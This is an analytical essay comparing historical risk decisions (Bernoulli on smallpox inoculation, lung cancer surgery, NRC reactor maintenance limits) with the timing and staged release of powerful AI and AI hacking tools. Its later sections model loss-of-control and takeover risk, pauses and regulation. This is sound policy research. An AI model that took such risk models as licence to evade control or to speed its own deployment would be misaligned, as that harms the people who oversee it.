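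Bernoulli had fairly good figures for how many people smallpox killed. In London it accounted for 19,745 of 260,875 deaths, or about 1 in 13. He had no records of the ages at which people caught it, so he assumed that each year 1 in 8 of the people who had never had smallpox caught it, and that 1 in 8 of those who caught it died. Someone who had never had it would therefore have a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it each year.

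Let ξ be the number of people still alive at age x, and s the number of them who have never had smallpox. Infection reduces s by an eighth each year. Other diseases kill the same proportion of people whether or not they have had smallpox, so those deaths do not affect the ratio of s to ξ. Smallpox deaths reduce ξ a little further, and the solution is

s = 8ξ / (7e^(x/8) + 1).

Bernoulli took the number of survivors at each age from a life table by the astronomer Edmond Halley, adjusted to start with 1,300 newborns. Of the 732 children alive at age 5, his equation gives 416 who have never had smallpox. He also used the equation to find the smallpox deaths at each age, then worked out how many of those children would have lived on if only other diseases could kill them.

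| Out of 1,300 newborns | With smallpox | Without smallpox | Inoculation at birth, killing 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at age 1 | 1,000 | 1,017 | 1,012 |
| Alive at age 25 | 565 | 644 | 641 |
| Average length of life | 26 years 7 months | 29 years 9 months | 29 years 7 months |

Bernoulli regarded a 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation as the worst case. That risk takes less than two months off the average life, compared with a gain of about three years. He thought the result would appeal to all reasonable men (Trohler, 2020). The result also doesn't depend much on the assumed risk. If inoculation killed 1 in 50, the average life would still be about 29 years 2 months.

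Inoculation carries a one-time step risk of 1 in 200, while going without it carries a continuing state risk of 1 in 64 a year. Inoculation is therefore as dangerous as about four months without it, so the break-even date comes before the child's first birthday.

Bernoulli also calculated that inoculation would lengthen the average life as long as it killed fewer than 100 in every 943 people, or 10.6 percent. Smallpox killed only about 8 percent of newborns in his model, so inoculation with a 10 percent risk would kill more people than smallpox did and still lengthen the average life. This is possible because a newborn killed by inoculation loses about 30 years on average, since many would soon have died of something else, while a typical smallpox victim has already survived infancy and loses about 40.

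### D'Alembert's objection

The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert supported inoculation but disputed the calculation. He imagined a 30-year-old who could expect to live another 30 years without inoculation and another 34 with it. He argued that comparing 30 with 34 is not enough and that a reasonable person might refuse, because inoculation means accepting a 1 in 200 chance of dying within a month in return for four extra years after the age of 60, when life is harder to enjoy.

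According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bernoulli, Daniel*, d'Alembert put the real risks of inoculation at 17 times those of smallpox, though he later moderated his objections. In Bernoulli's figures, which of the two looks more dangerous depends on the period considered. Over a lifetime, smallpox kills about 1 in 13 people, 15 times the assumed risk of inoculation. Over one month, smallpox kills only 1 in 768 of those who have never had it, so inoculation is about four times as dangerous as smallpox.

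The objection is weaker than it looks, because the extra years do not come at the end of everyone's life. In Bernoulli's model, about 1 newborn in 13 gains some 40 years and the others gain nothing. By accepting the early risk, parents give their child a better chance of growing up. D'Alembert's case is stronger for an adult who is unlikely to catch smallpox. If that person's chance of dying of it is 1 in 1,000 a year, the smallpox risk avoided takes five years to equal the risk of inoculation. Bernoulli made his assumptions mainly for people under about 20, and he accepted that older people might need special calculations.

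Most of the objection no longer applies when a government chooses for a population. If it inoculates 100,000 newborns a year, it can expect about 500 deaths from the procedure and roughly 7,700 fewer deaths from smallpox. Once the programme has run for some years, the deaths and the benefits occur in the same years, so the government does not have to give up good years now for poor ones later.

The objection still limits what a government may do to its citizens. Bernoulli argued that even a death rate of 10.6 percent from inoculation would benefit society, because the losses would fall on children "useless to the State" and more people would be alive from about age 15 onwards. Few people today would accept that reasoning. An overall benefit is a good reason to offer and recommend inoculation, but it does not by itself justify forcing it on someone who would rather avoid the immediate risk.

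Inoculation also affected people who had no say in it, because an inoculated person could infect others. Bernoulli estimated that natural smallpox was 32 times as great a source of infection as universal inoculation would be. This risk to others is the closest parallel to publishing a flaw-finding tool, where most of the early danger falls on people other than the publisher. D'Alembert's example of the 30-year-old is a poor guide to such a decision, because the person who takes the risk also gets the extra years.

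A safer alternative arrived in 1796, when Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a much milder disease, protected people against smallpox. Parents who decided in 1760 to wait for a safer method would have waited 36 years, but Bernoulli estimated that half of smallpox deaths occurred before the age of four and a half.

### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

Lung cancer patients in the 1970s faced a similar choice between surgery and radiation. Surgery could offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy, but some patients died from the operation itself. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer about their attitudes to these risks, then combined the answers with survival data for both treatments. The patients were quite averse to any risk of immediate death, and radiation came out as the better choice for several of them.

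Researchers usually measure this aversion by offering an imaginary gamble. Suppose a patient has no preference between living for two years for certain and taking an even chance of ten years or immediate death. The first two years are then worth as much to that patient as the next eight, so a treatment that risks them has to offer a lot in return. McNeil and colleagues concluded that doctors should consider patients' attitudes as well as survival rates. Doing so partly answers d'Alembert, because each person decides how much an early year is worth.

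In 1982 McNeil and Pauker, with Harold Sox and Amos Tversky, studied how the description of the two treatments, surgery and radiation, affected people's choices. Of 100 surgical patients, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 radiation patients, the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. When the researchers described these outcomes as numbers of survivors, 18 percent of people chose radiation, compared with 44 percent when they described them as numbers of deaths. A developer announcing a risky release could sway the public in the same way, so it should report both the harm it expects to cause and the harm it expects to prevent.

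### When survival curves cross

If we plot the share of patients still alive against time, the curves for surgery and radiation cross, which makes them hard to summarize with the usual statistics. Trials often report a hazard ratio, the death rate with one treatment divided by the death rate with the other. A single ratio is a good summary only if it stays about the same throughout the trial. When it starts above one and ends below one, the average depends on how long the researchers followed the patients. The log-rank test, the standard test for a difference in survival, adds up the differences in deaths over time. Extra deaths early in the trial can therefore cancel out fewer deaths later, and the test may find no difference.

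Statisticians can instead use restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen date. The earlier example of withholding or deploying a capability used the same measure of expected years. The values in the table below assume straight lines between the 1982 figures.

| Cut-off | Alive, surgery | Alive, radiation | Average years lived, surgery | Average years lived, radiation |
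|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68 percent | 77 percent | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 years | 51 percent | 50 percent | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| 5 years | 34 percent | 22 percent | 2.83 | 2.87 |

At five years, far more surgery patients than radiation patients are alive, but the radiation patients have lived slightly longer on average. The average for surgery becomes higher three or four months later, because more of its patients are still alive to add to it. Since the choice of cut-off can determine which treatment looks better, researchers should set it before they see the results. It also helps to publish the full survival curves.

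Surgery becomes better than radiation at a different time on each of three measures. Its death rate is lower after about one year, its share of patients still alive is higher after about 2.7 years, and its average time lived is longer after about 5.3 years. In the example of deploying a capability, the same three changes came at years 2, 12 and about 23.5, so a fall in the hazard rate shows only that the first has happened.

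A falling death rate can also be misleading if the operation kills the frailest patients first. The survivors then die at a lower rate partly because they were healthier to begin with. Similarly, if attacks put the most poorly defended companies out of business, the rate of break-ins among the rest will fall even if none of them has become safer. Trials avoid this mistake by counting every patient from the day they are assigned to a treatment. A study of a software release should likewise start on the release date and include the companies that later failed.

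### Taking a reactor's safety equipment out of service

Nuclear plants regularly take safety equipment out of service for maintenance while the reactor is running. This temporarily raises the core-damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor's core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first only recommended that operators assess this risk beforehand. Its inspectors then found some plants had skipped the assessment, in some cases with a significant increase in risk, according to the NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018). In 1999 the agency required operators to assess and manage the increase.

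Most of the numerical limits come from an industry guideline called NUMARC 93-01, which the NRC accepts as one way to comply. It has a limit for the risk at any moment and others for the whole outage:

- Operators should think carefully before letting the core-damage frequency exceed 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) a year, and should do so only for very short periods.
- They should not normally start an outage that adds more than 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) to the probability of core damage.
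- If an outage adds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, they should take extra precautions. Below 10⁻⁶, normal working practices are enough.

There are also limits on the probability of a large early release of radioactive material, and these are ten times stricter. The added probability of core damage is

added frequency × hours out of service / 8,760,

since a year has 8,760 hours. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) works through an invented example. A plant whose core-damage frequency is normally 10⁻⁶ a year takes an emergency generator and some cooling equipment out of service for 100 hours. The frequency rises by 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ a year, to just under the momentary limit. The added probability is 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ × 100 / 8,760, or 10⁻⁵, which is exactly the most that the guideline normally allows. In about four days the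 plant takes on ten times the risk of a normal year.

In the example, the operator has overlooked that another group is working on the grid connection, contractors are using cranes nearby, and a backup battery is also under maintenance. Missing parts then extend the outage by 18 hours. When an analyst includes all this, the added frequency is 6.09 × 10⁻³ a year and the added probability is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. The overlapping work multiplies the added probability by about seven, while the extra hours raise it by only 18 percent.

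The table compares these results with two further invented outages.

| Outage | Added frequency per year | Length | Added probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC example, as planned | 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Just within both limits |
| NRC example, corrected | 6.09 × 10⁻³ | 118 hours | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Over both limits |
| Short and severe | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 hour | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Over the momentary limit only |
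| Long and mild | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 90 days | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Over the total limit only |

A limit on momentary risk is useful even if only the total chance of a core-damage accident matters, because estimates can be wrong and work can overrun. At a risk of 10⁻³ a year, a plant takes about 88 hours to add 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, so its staff have time to notice a mistake. At 5 × 10⁻³ a year, they have less than 18 hours. For the same reason, a developer that cares only about total risk could still limit the peak after a release.

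The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177, revised in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), covers a different decision. A plant's licence limits how long each piece of safety equipment may be out of service before the reactor has to shut down, and operators can ask for more time. The guide treats an outage as a small risk if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. The 100-hour outage adds ten times as much and would have to end after about ten hours to qualify. The stricter figure makes sense because an operator can use a permanent extension repeatedly, and small risks add up. Twenty outages a year that each raise the probability by 9 × 10⁻⁷ would raise it by 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ in total.

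In the 2011 version of the guide, the NRC also considered what would happen without the extension. Shutting down a reactor has risks of its own, especially if the equipment under repair is part of the system that cools the reactor after shutdown, so the safest choice may be to keep it running. Maintenance may also make equipment less likely to fail later, but the guide's method leaves out this benefit because there are no data to support it. Leaving out unsupported benefits is a sensible rule for any promised fall in risk. A developer that expects a release to make software safer should first ask whether the early danger would be acceptable without that benefit.

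Operators can lower the risk of an outage by having parts ready, practising on a mock-up, working day and night, and keeping other work away from the backup equipment. The benefit of these precautions is hard to calculate, so NRC inspectors use a rule of thumb when they judge how serious a failure to manage risk was. They divide the estimated risk by ten if the operator took three or more kinds of precaution. The precautions have close parallels in software. Vendors can prepare patches before they disclose a flaw, and developers can avoid releasing several powerful tools in the same month.

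### Where the comparison fails

Bernoulli could count smallpox deaths, and cancer researchers can follow their patients. Reactor core damage is too rare to count, but engineers can estimate its frequency from the failure records of pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has comparable records for a new AI capability, so a developer who promised to keep the added risk below 10⁻⁵ would be guessing. The developer could still compare the risks of two ways of releasing the same tool.

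A nuclear plant operator can often cut short a temporary rise in risk by returning equipment to service early. No one could withdraw the attack tool ARTEX once others had copied its code, so a developer has to apply any limit on peak risk before release.

Surgical patients can refuse an operation. People near a nuclear plant cannot refuse an outage, but a regulator sets limits to protect them and its inspectors check the operator's work. The South Korean bank customers whom ARTEX put at risk had neither protection.

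The most important difference is that attackers react to information about weaknesses. Smallpox could not target unprotected children, and announcing that a main generator is under repair does not make the backup more likely to fail. But if attackers learn that hospitals will need a month to install a patch, they can concentrate their attacks in that month. Multiplying last year's attack rate by the length of the exposure would then underestimate the number of attacks.

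Nuclear plants must also defend against attackers. The NRC describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their likely weapons and skills, and tests the guards in mock attacks, rather than relying on accident frequencies. A developer could test a planned release similarly, by giving the tool to a skilled team and seeing how far the team gets against the typical defences of hospitals that have not yet patched.

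## Is it safer to pass through the dangerous period quickly or slowly?

Nuclear plant operators work day and night to shorten a risky outage, because the danger adds up with every hour. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole, and argue that the world should often hurry through a dangerous stage of development. People who want to slow AI development reply that making AI safe takes time.

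### The case for hurrying

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Let δ(A) be the hazard rate at level A, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. We can then add up total risk level by level instead of year by year:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Suppose technology passes through three dangerous levels and then becomes perfectly safe. The factor 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level, so doubling the speed halves the risk at every level.

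| Technology level | Hazard rate | Risk at 10 years per level | Risk at 5 years per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 percent a year | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 2 percent a year | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 percent a year | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total risk | | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Chance of escape | | 70.5 percent | 83.9 percent |

Risk peaks at 2 percent a year at either speed, but the faster world reaches the peak in year 5 instead of year 10. By year 10 the faster world has accumulated a total risk of 0.125, compared with 0.05 in the slower one, so hurrying looks like a mistake at that point. The faster world has the lower total risk only after a little over 16 years.

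Stopping at level 1 would be safer than either crossing for a while. At 0.5 percent a year, it takes 35 years to accumulate as much risk as the fast crossing. But the cumulative risk keeps growing, so a world that stays there forever is certain to suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

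The argument depends on reaching safety eventually. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed, and hurrying can make it happen sooner.

### When hurrying does not help

Speed reduces state risk but not step risk. If moving up to each of the three levels adds 0.05 to total risk, the total is 0.50 for the slow crossing and 0.325 for the fast one. If all the risk came from the steps, speed would make no difference.

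Hurrying could also make each step more dangerous, for example by leaving no time to learn from the previous one. Suppose the three steps together add a risk of 0.875/T, where T is the number of years spent at each level. State risk is 0.035T, so the total is lowest, at 0.35, when T is 5. It rises to about 0.44 if the world spends either 2.5 or 10 years at each level.

The December 2025 version of the paper gives this compromise more prominence. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business site, quotes a passage that explains why. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation, the safest growth rate is finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. The article concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is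 outrun." This overstates the result, which rules out standing still forever but leaves open the possibility that the world is already growing faster than the safest rate.

Another exception arises when some of the protection comes with the passage of time. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the hazard rate to A·x, where A is technology and x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology advances. The factor x could represent safety policies and tools that improve independently of A. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its total over an unlimited future is finite only if k is below 1.

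Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year. With k = 0.5, total risk is

0.01 × ∫ (1 + t)^(−1.5) dt = 0.02,

so the world has a 98 percent chance of escaping forever. With k = 1.5, the exponent is −0.5, and total risk up to year t is 0.02 × (√(1 + t) − 1). That is 0.18 after 99 years and 1.98 after 9,999 years, and it grows without limit. The hazard rate falls steadily in the faster world too, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

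This exception matters a great deal for AI. The argument for hurrying applies when everything that affects the hazard rate, including laws, institutions and defences, speeds up together. A company that trains stronger models faster speeds up only some of those factors.

### Why a richer world might become safer

The simple model offers no reason to expect technology to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a reason in how people spend money as they grow richer. In their second model, society consumes a share x of what its technology could provide and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α · x^β, where A is the level of technology, so better technology raises it and consuming a smaller share lowers it.

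Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot. The parameter γ measures how quickly its value falls. If γ is 1.5, a society with four times the consumption gains only half as much from another 1 percent. Survival does not lose value like this, so a richer society is willing to give up a larger share of its consumption for safety. Under the best policy, once society is already paying for safety, the hazard rate in this example eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. This wealth effect produces the paper's "existential risk Kuznets curve". In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which fits the economic estimates cited in the paper.

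Their simulation starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. The rate begins to fall around 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so hurrying helps only slightly in this example. With their parameters, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years. Consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, although technology would allow 2 percent, because a growing share of resources goes to safety.

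### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad doubts that we are living through a temporary "time of perils". *Summary* (Harris 2023), a digest of one of his papers, explains that only a quite strong version of this hypothesis would make reducing extinction risk overwhelmingly important. The dangerous period must last less than 50 centuries, and the risk must then stay below 1 percent per century. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate takes more than six centuries after its peak to fall below 1 percent per century.

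Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, but raises three objections to an earlier model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020:

- In that model risk comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks, such as engineered pathogens, probably come from technology.
- More safety work may not be enough. A technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could have mining and military uses that make an impact more likely.
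- Governments may not follow the best policy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It answers the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. It deals with the second by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that society can always reduce risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Without that condition, humanity could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero, and speed would hardly matter. They accept that the third objection limits their conclusion, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. They still think that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. They therefore describe a mechanism by which risk could fall, but give no evidence that it is already falling.

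Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period. Some commenters on Harris's summary thought AI was the main reason to expect the period to end. One of them, Wei Dai, argued that a civilisation whose technology had stopped producing surprises could defend itself against every known danger. Another commenter, titotal, called it wishful thinking to expect AI to reduce all such risks to almost zero.

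### A monthly ceiling and a limit on delay

Gan argues for slowing down to give safety research time to work. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard rate of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The delay is limited because a rival could otherwise take the lead.

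Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−S). The final AI system would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, while the ceiling is 0.0492. Safety knowledge therefore has to reduce the hazard rate by a factor of about 57, which requires

S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

A laboratory that used all its computing power for safety research would need at least 17.2 months to reach this level. The regulator can allow 30 months, which is the normal 18 months plus a 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can fulfil both promises.

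In Gan's main strategy, learn-then-replay, the laboratory stops making its AI more capable for the first 12 months and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the original research takes one eighth of the total instead of one half, which leaves seven eighths for safety research. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan's results leave open whether any strategy would let it keep both if that figure is between 0.57 and 0.69.

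At the 0.69 level, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the productivity Gan assumes. But under learn-then-replay, customers get no AI services from the laboratory for 30 months. If the regulator can be confident that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning is enough to reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 8 percent, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services.

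Waiting works so well in this model because the early systems are relatively safe. The hazard rate at the start is only 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds less than 0.03 to total risk. At full speed, three quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months. A pause is therefore most useful before the dangerous systems exist. If the laboratory keeps doing its usual amount of safety research, pausing after about month 16 increases total risk, because the current system is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

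The ceiling on the hazard rate would not by itself guarantee a low total risk. A hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a total risk of 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard rate stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

### How much do Gan's numbers depend on judgement?

Gan's main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. The group supplied the 75 percent figure and judged that strict regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan used the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research would have to be. The large benefit from waiting therefore depends partly on the group's judgement that regulation would help a lot.

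Other forecasts are lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If we scale the model's hazard rates down so that full speed has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, learn-then-replay reduces that chance to about 0.6 percent. The proportional reduction is similar, but the delay prevents much less expected harm.

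Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the final AI system is complete, perhaps because a system still under human control can help make its successors safe. This is optimistic, since the final system is the most dangerous one in the model. At the 0.69 productivity level, it would still have a hazard rate of about 0.025 a month just from existing. If that continued for a year without further safety research, the chance of catastrophe under learn-then-replay would rise from 8 percent to over 30 percent. Full speed would be even worse, because its final hazard rate is far higher.

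If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's model supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner. In that case, a rule limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power slows development and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system.

A pause can affect risk differently from a steady slowdown, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory can move faster afterwards. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. The pause would no longer lower the risk if catching up rapidly made each step much riskier.

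### How long is a delay worth?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching an AI far more capable than people to performing heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill them if it isn't treated, and waiting for a better surgeon means living with the disease for longer. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

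In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would stop ageing and give them about 1,400. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The launch is worth it on this measure even if x is as high as 97 percent. The result relies heavily on the enormous gain in lifespan. If success would extend the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

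The calculation changes when people can wait for the risk to fall. Suppose the launch risk is 40 percent today and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. With each year of waiting, existing people lose about one fortieth of their chance of living to see the launch. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, they should wait about seven years, until the launch risk is a little under 20 percent. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

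The answer is very different if the aim is to avoid extinction. If humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the same launch should be delayed by about 37 years, until its risk is around 1 percent. Waiting is worse for people alive today because some would die of old age first, but those deaths do not bring humanity closer to extinction. Bostrom leaves an analysis that counts future generations for later work. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) similarly concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more.

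Olle Häggström, who at 58 has a personal interest in longer life, still rejects the gamble. In *full speed ahead*, he criticises Bostrom's paper and calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers the wealth that AI could bring and finds that a planner acting for humanity, with realistic aversion to risk, would pay a great deal to reduce even a low chance of extinction. The planner might prefer not to build such an AI if some risk remained. The reason is closely related to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's wealth effect. If there is a limit to how much better off extra consumption can make people, even enormous wealth cannot make up for a substantial chance of losing everything.

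### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, which Gan says could give safety research an extra year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, argues that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed and that developers and governments can change it. It sets out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that one proposal is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

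This rule targets the feedback that accelerates progress, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Gan tests a much stronger version, requiring laboratories to do research with models that are 21 months old. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, its effect on the chance of catastrophe ranges from an increase of 12 percentage points to a decrease of 36. It can raise the risk because it mostly adds time near the end, when the systems in use are most dangerous.

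Short waits would have smaller effects. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 14 days of a laboratory's usual safety research reduces later hazard by about 4 percent, and 60 to 90 days reduces it by 16 to 22 percent. Waits before successive models could add up to more, but only if companies use the time for safety research and the dangerous models are not already in wide use.

AI companies have a stake in how fast the field moves. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. The argument for waiting may still be right, but the companies' interests are a good reason for someone else to set the pace and check how they use the time.

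### Does protection come from progress or from time?

The case for hurrying is strongest when protection comes from progress itself, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, and the case for slowing when it builds up month by month, as in Gan's. In practice, protection may depend on both progress and time. Gan finds that if safety research becomes three times as productive on the most advanced systems, and half of what researchers learn early is useless by the end, a 12-month pause works best when it starts in month 9. That leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

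Better flaw-finding tools help defenders find more flaws, but installing patches takes time. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, suppose the share each side can find rises steadily from 10 to 90 percent, over either 24 or 12 months. Defenders' patches take effect after a fixed delay. The table adds up the flaws attackers can use over the first 48 months, counting one flaw usable for one month as one flaw-month.

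| Delay before patches take effect | Total, slow progress | Total, fast progress | Peak, slow progress | Peak, fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 688 flaw-months | 560 flaw-months | 25 flaws | 25 flaws |
| 6 months | 972 flaw-months | 880 flaw-months | 36 flaws | 49 flaws |
| 24 months | 2,160 flaw-months | 2,160 flaw-months | 81 flaws | 81 flaws |

With no delay, faster progress reduces the total by 19 percent and leaves the peak unchanged, as one would expect from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. With a six-month delay, it reduces the total by only 9 percent and raises the peak by about a third. With a two-year delay, speed makes no difference to the total. The slow path is at its peak of 81 usable flaws only briefly, while the fast path stays at that level for a year, which would be much worse if damage grows faster than the number of flaws.

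A bank that patches within days may therefore gain from rapid progress in these tools, while a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment gains nothing and spends longer at peak risk. Shortening the hospital's delay from 24 months to 6 would cut its total risk by more than half, whether progress is fast or slow.

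## Can the peak be lowered by giving defenders access first?

A developer can give defenders a head start through staged access, which means releasing a capability to chosen defenders before making it generally available. The defenders can then repair flaws while attackers still have weaker tools, which may reduce the early rise in risk without giving up the later benefit.

In an earlier example, defenders adopted a tool six months after attackers, which added 0.12 to total risk. Giving defenders access four months early would cut that lag to two months and the added risk to 0.04. If each side takes 24 months to adopt the tool, the widest gap between attackers' and defenders' adoption would fall by about two-thirds, from 25 percent to about 8 percent. If each side adopts it within three months, the widest gap would fall by only a third, from 100 percent to 67 percent, so a head start lowers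 the peak by a smaller proportion when a tool spreads quickly.

### Why defenders can get a head start

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the developers who spend most on training usually reach a new capability first. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but the biggest spenders can also afford a higher level than before (the performance effect).

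The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. If the cost of a $1 billion model fell at that rate, a developer with $500 million could match it after six months and one with $100 million after about 20 months. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use the time before others catch up to build defences, but warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, even a better model may not be enough to stop attackers.

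In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears, or becomes clearly foreseeable, and when it is widely available. Toner argues against trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading, because regulators would at first have to watch only a few large computing centres, but eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner considers it more realistic to delay the spread for a while and use the time to train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools and plan for recovery. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because people can start preparing sooner. But Toner warns that the buffer could still be too short, for example if somebody finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

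*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, IAPS, 2025) proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny high-risk ones to everyone except selected defenders. The report also proposes small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing a year later (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026).

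### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit*, the July 2026 paper by Landolt and colleagues, models staged access as a game of 48 weekly rounds. An AI laboratory moves first by choosing how many weeks to reserve its new model for the defender. It can also release the model to both sides at once, or withhold it from both for the whole game.

The defender has to detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch at a steady rate, and every machine has it after nine weeks. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it. Each side attempts one action a week, and a better model makes each action more likely to succeed.

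An attack does one unit of damage to the defender if no machine has the patch, and proportionally less as more machines get it. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Each action also lowers the defender's score by 0.05. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's score minus 0.05 for each week it keeps the model from the attacker.

If an action succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. In the paper, an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 0.31 chance each week of finding a flaw and a 0.26 chance each week of writing an exploit, so a working exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, on average. The same calculation gives the following averages for a single flaw.

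| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

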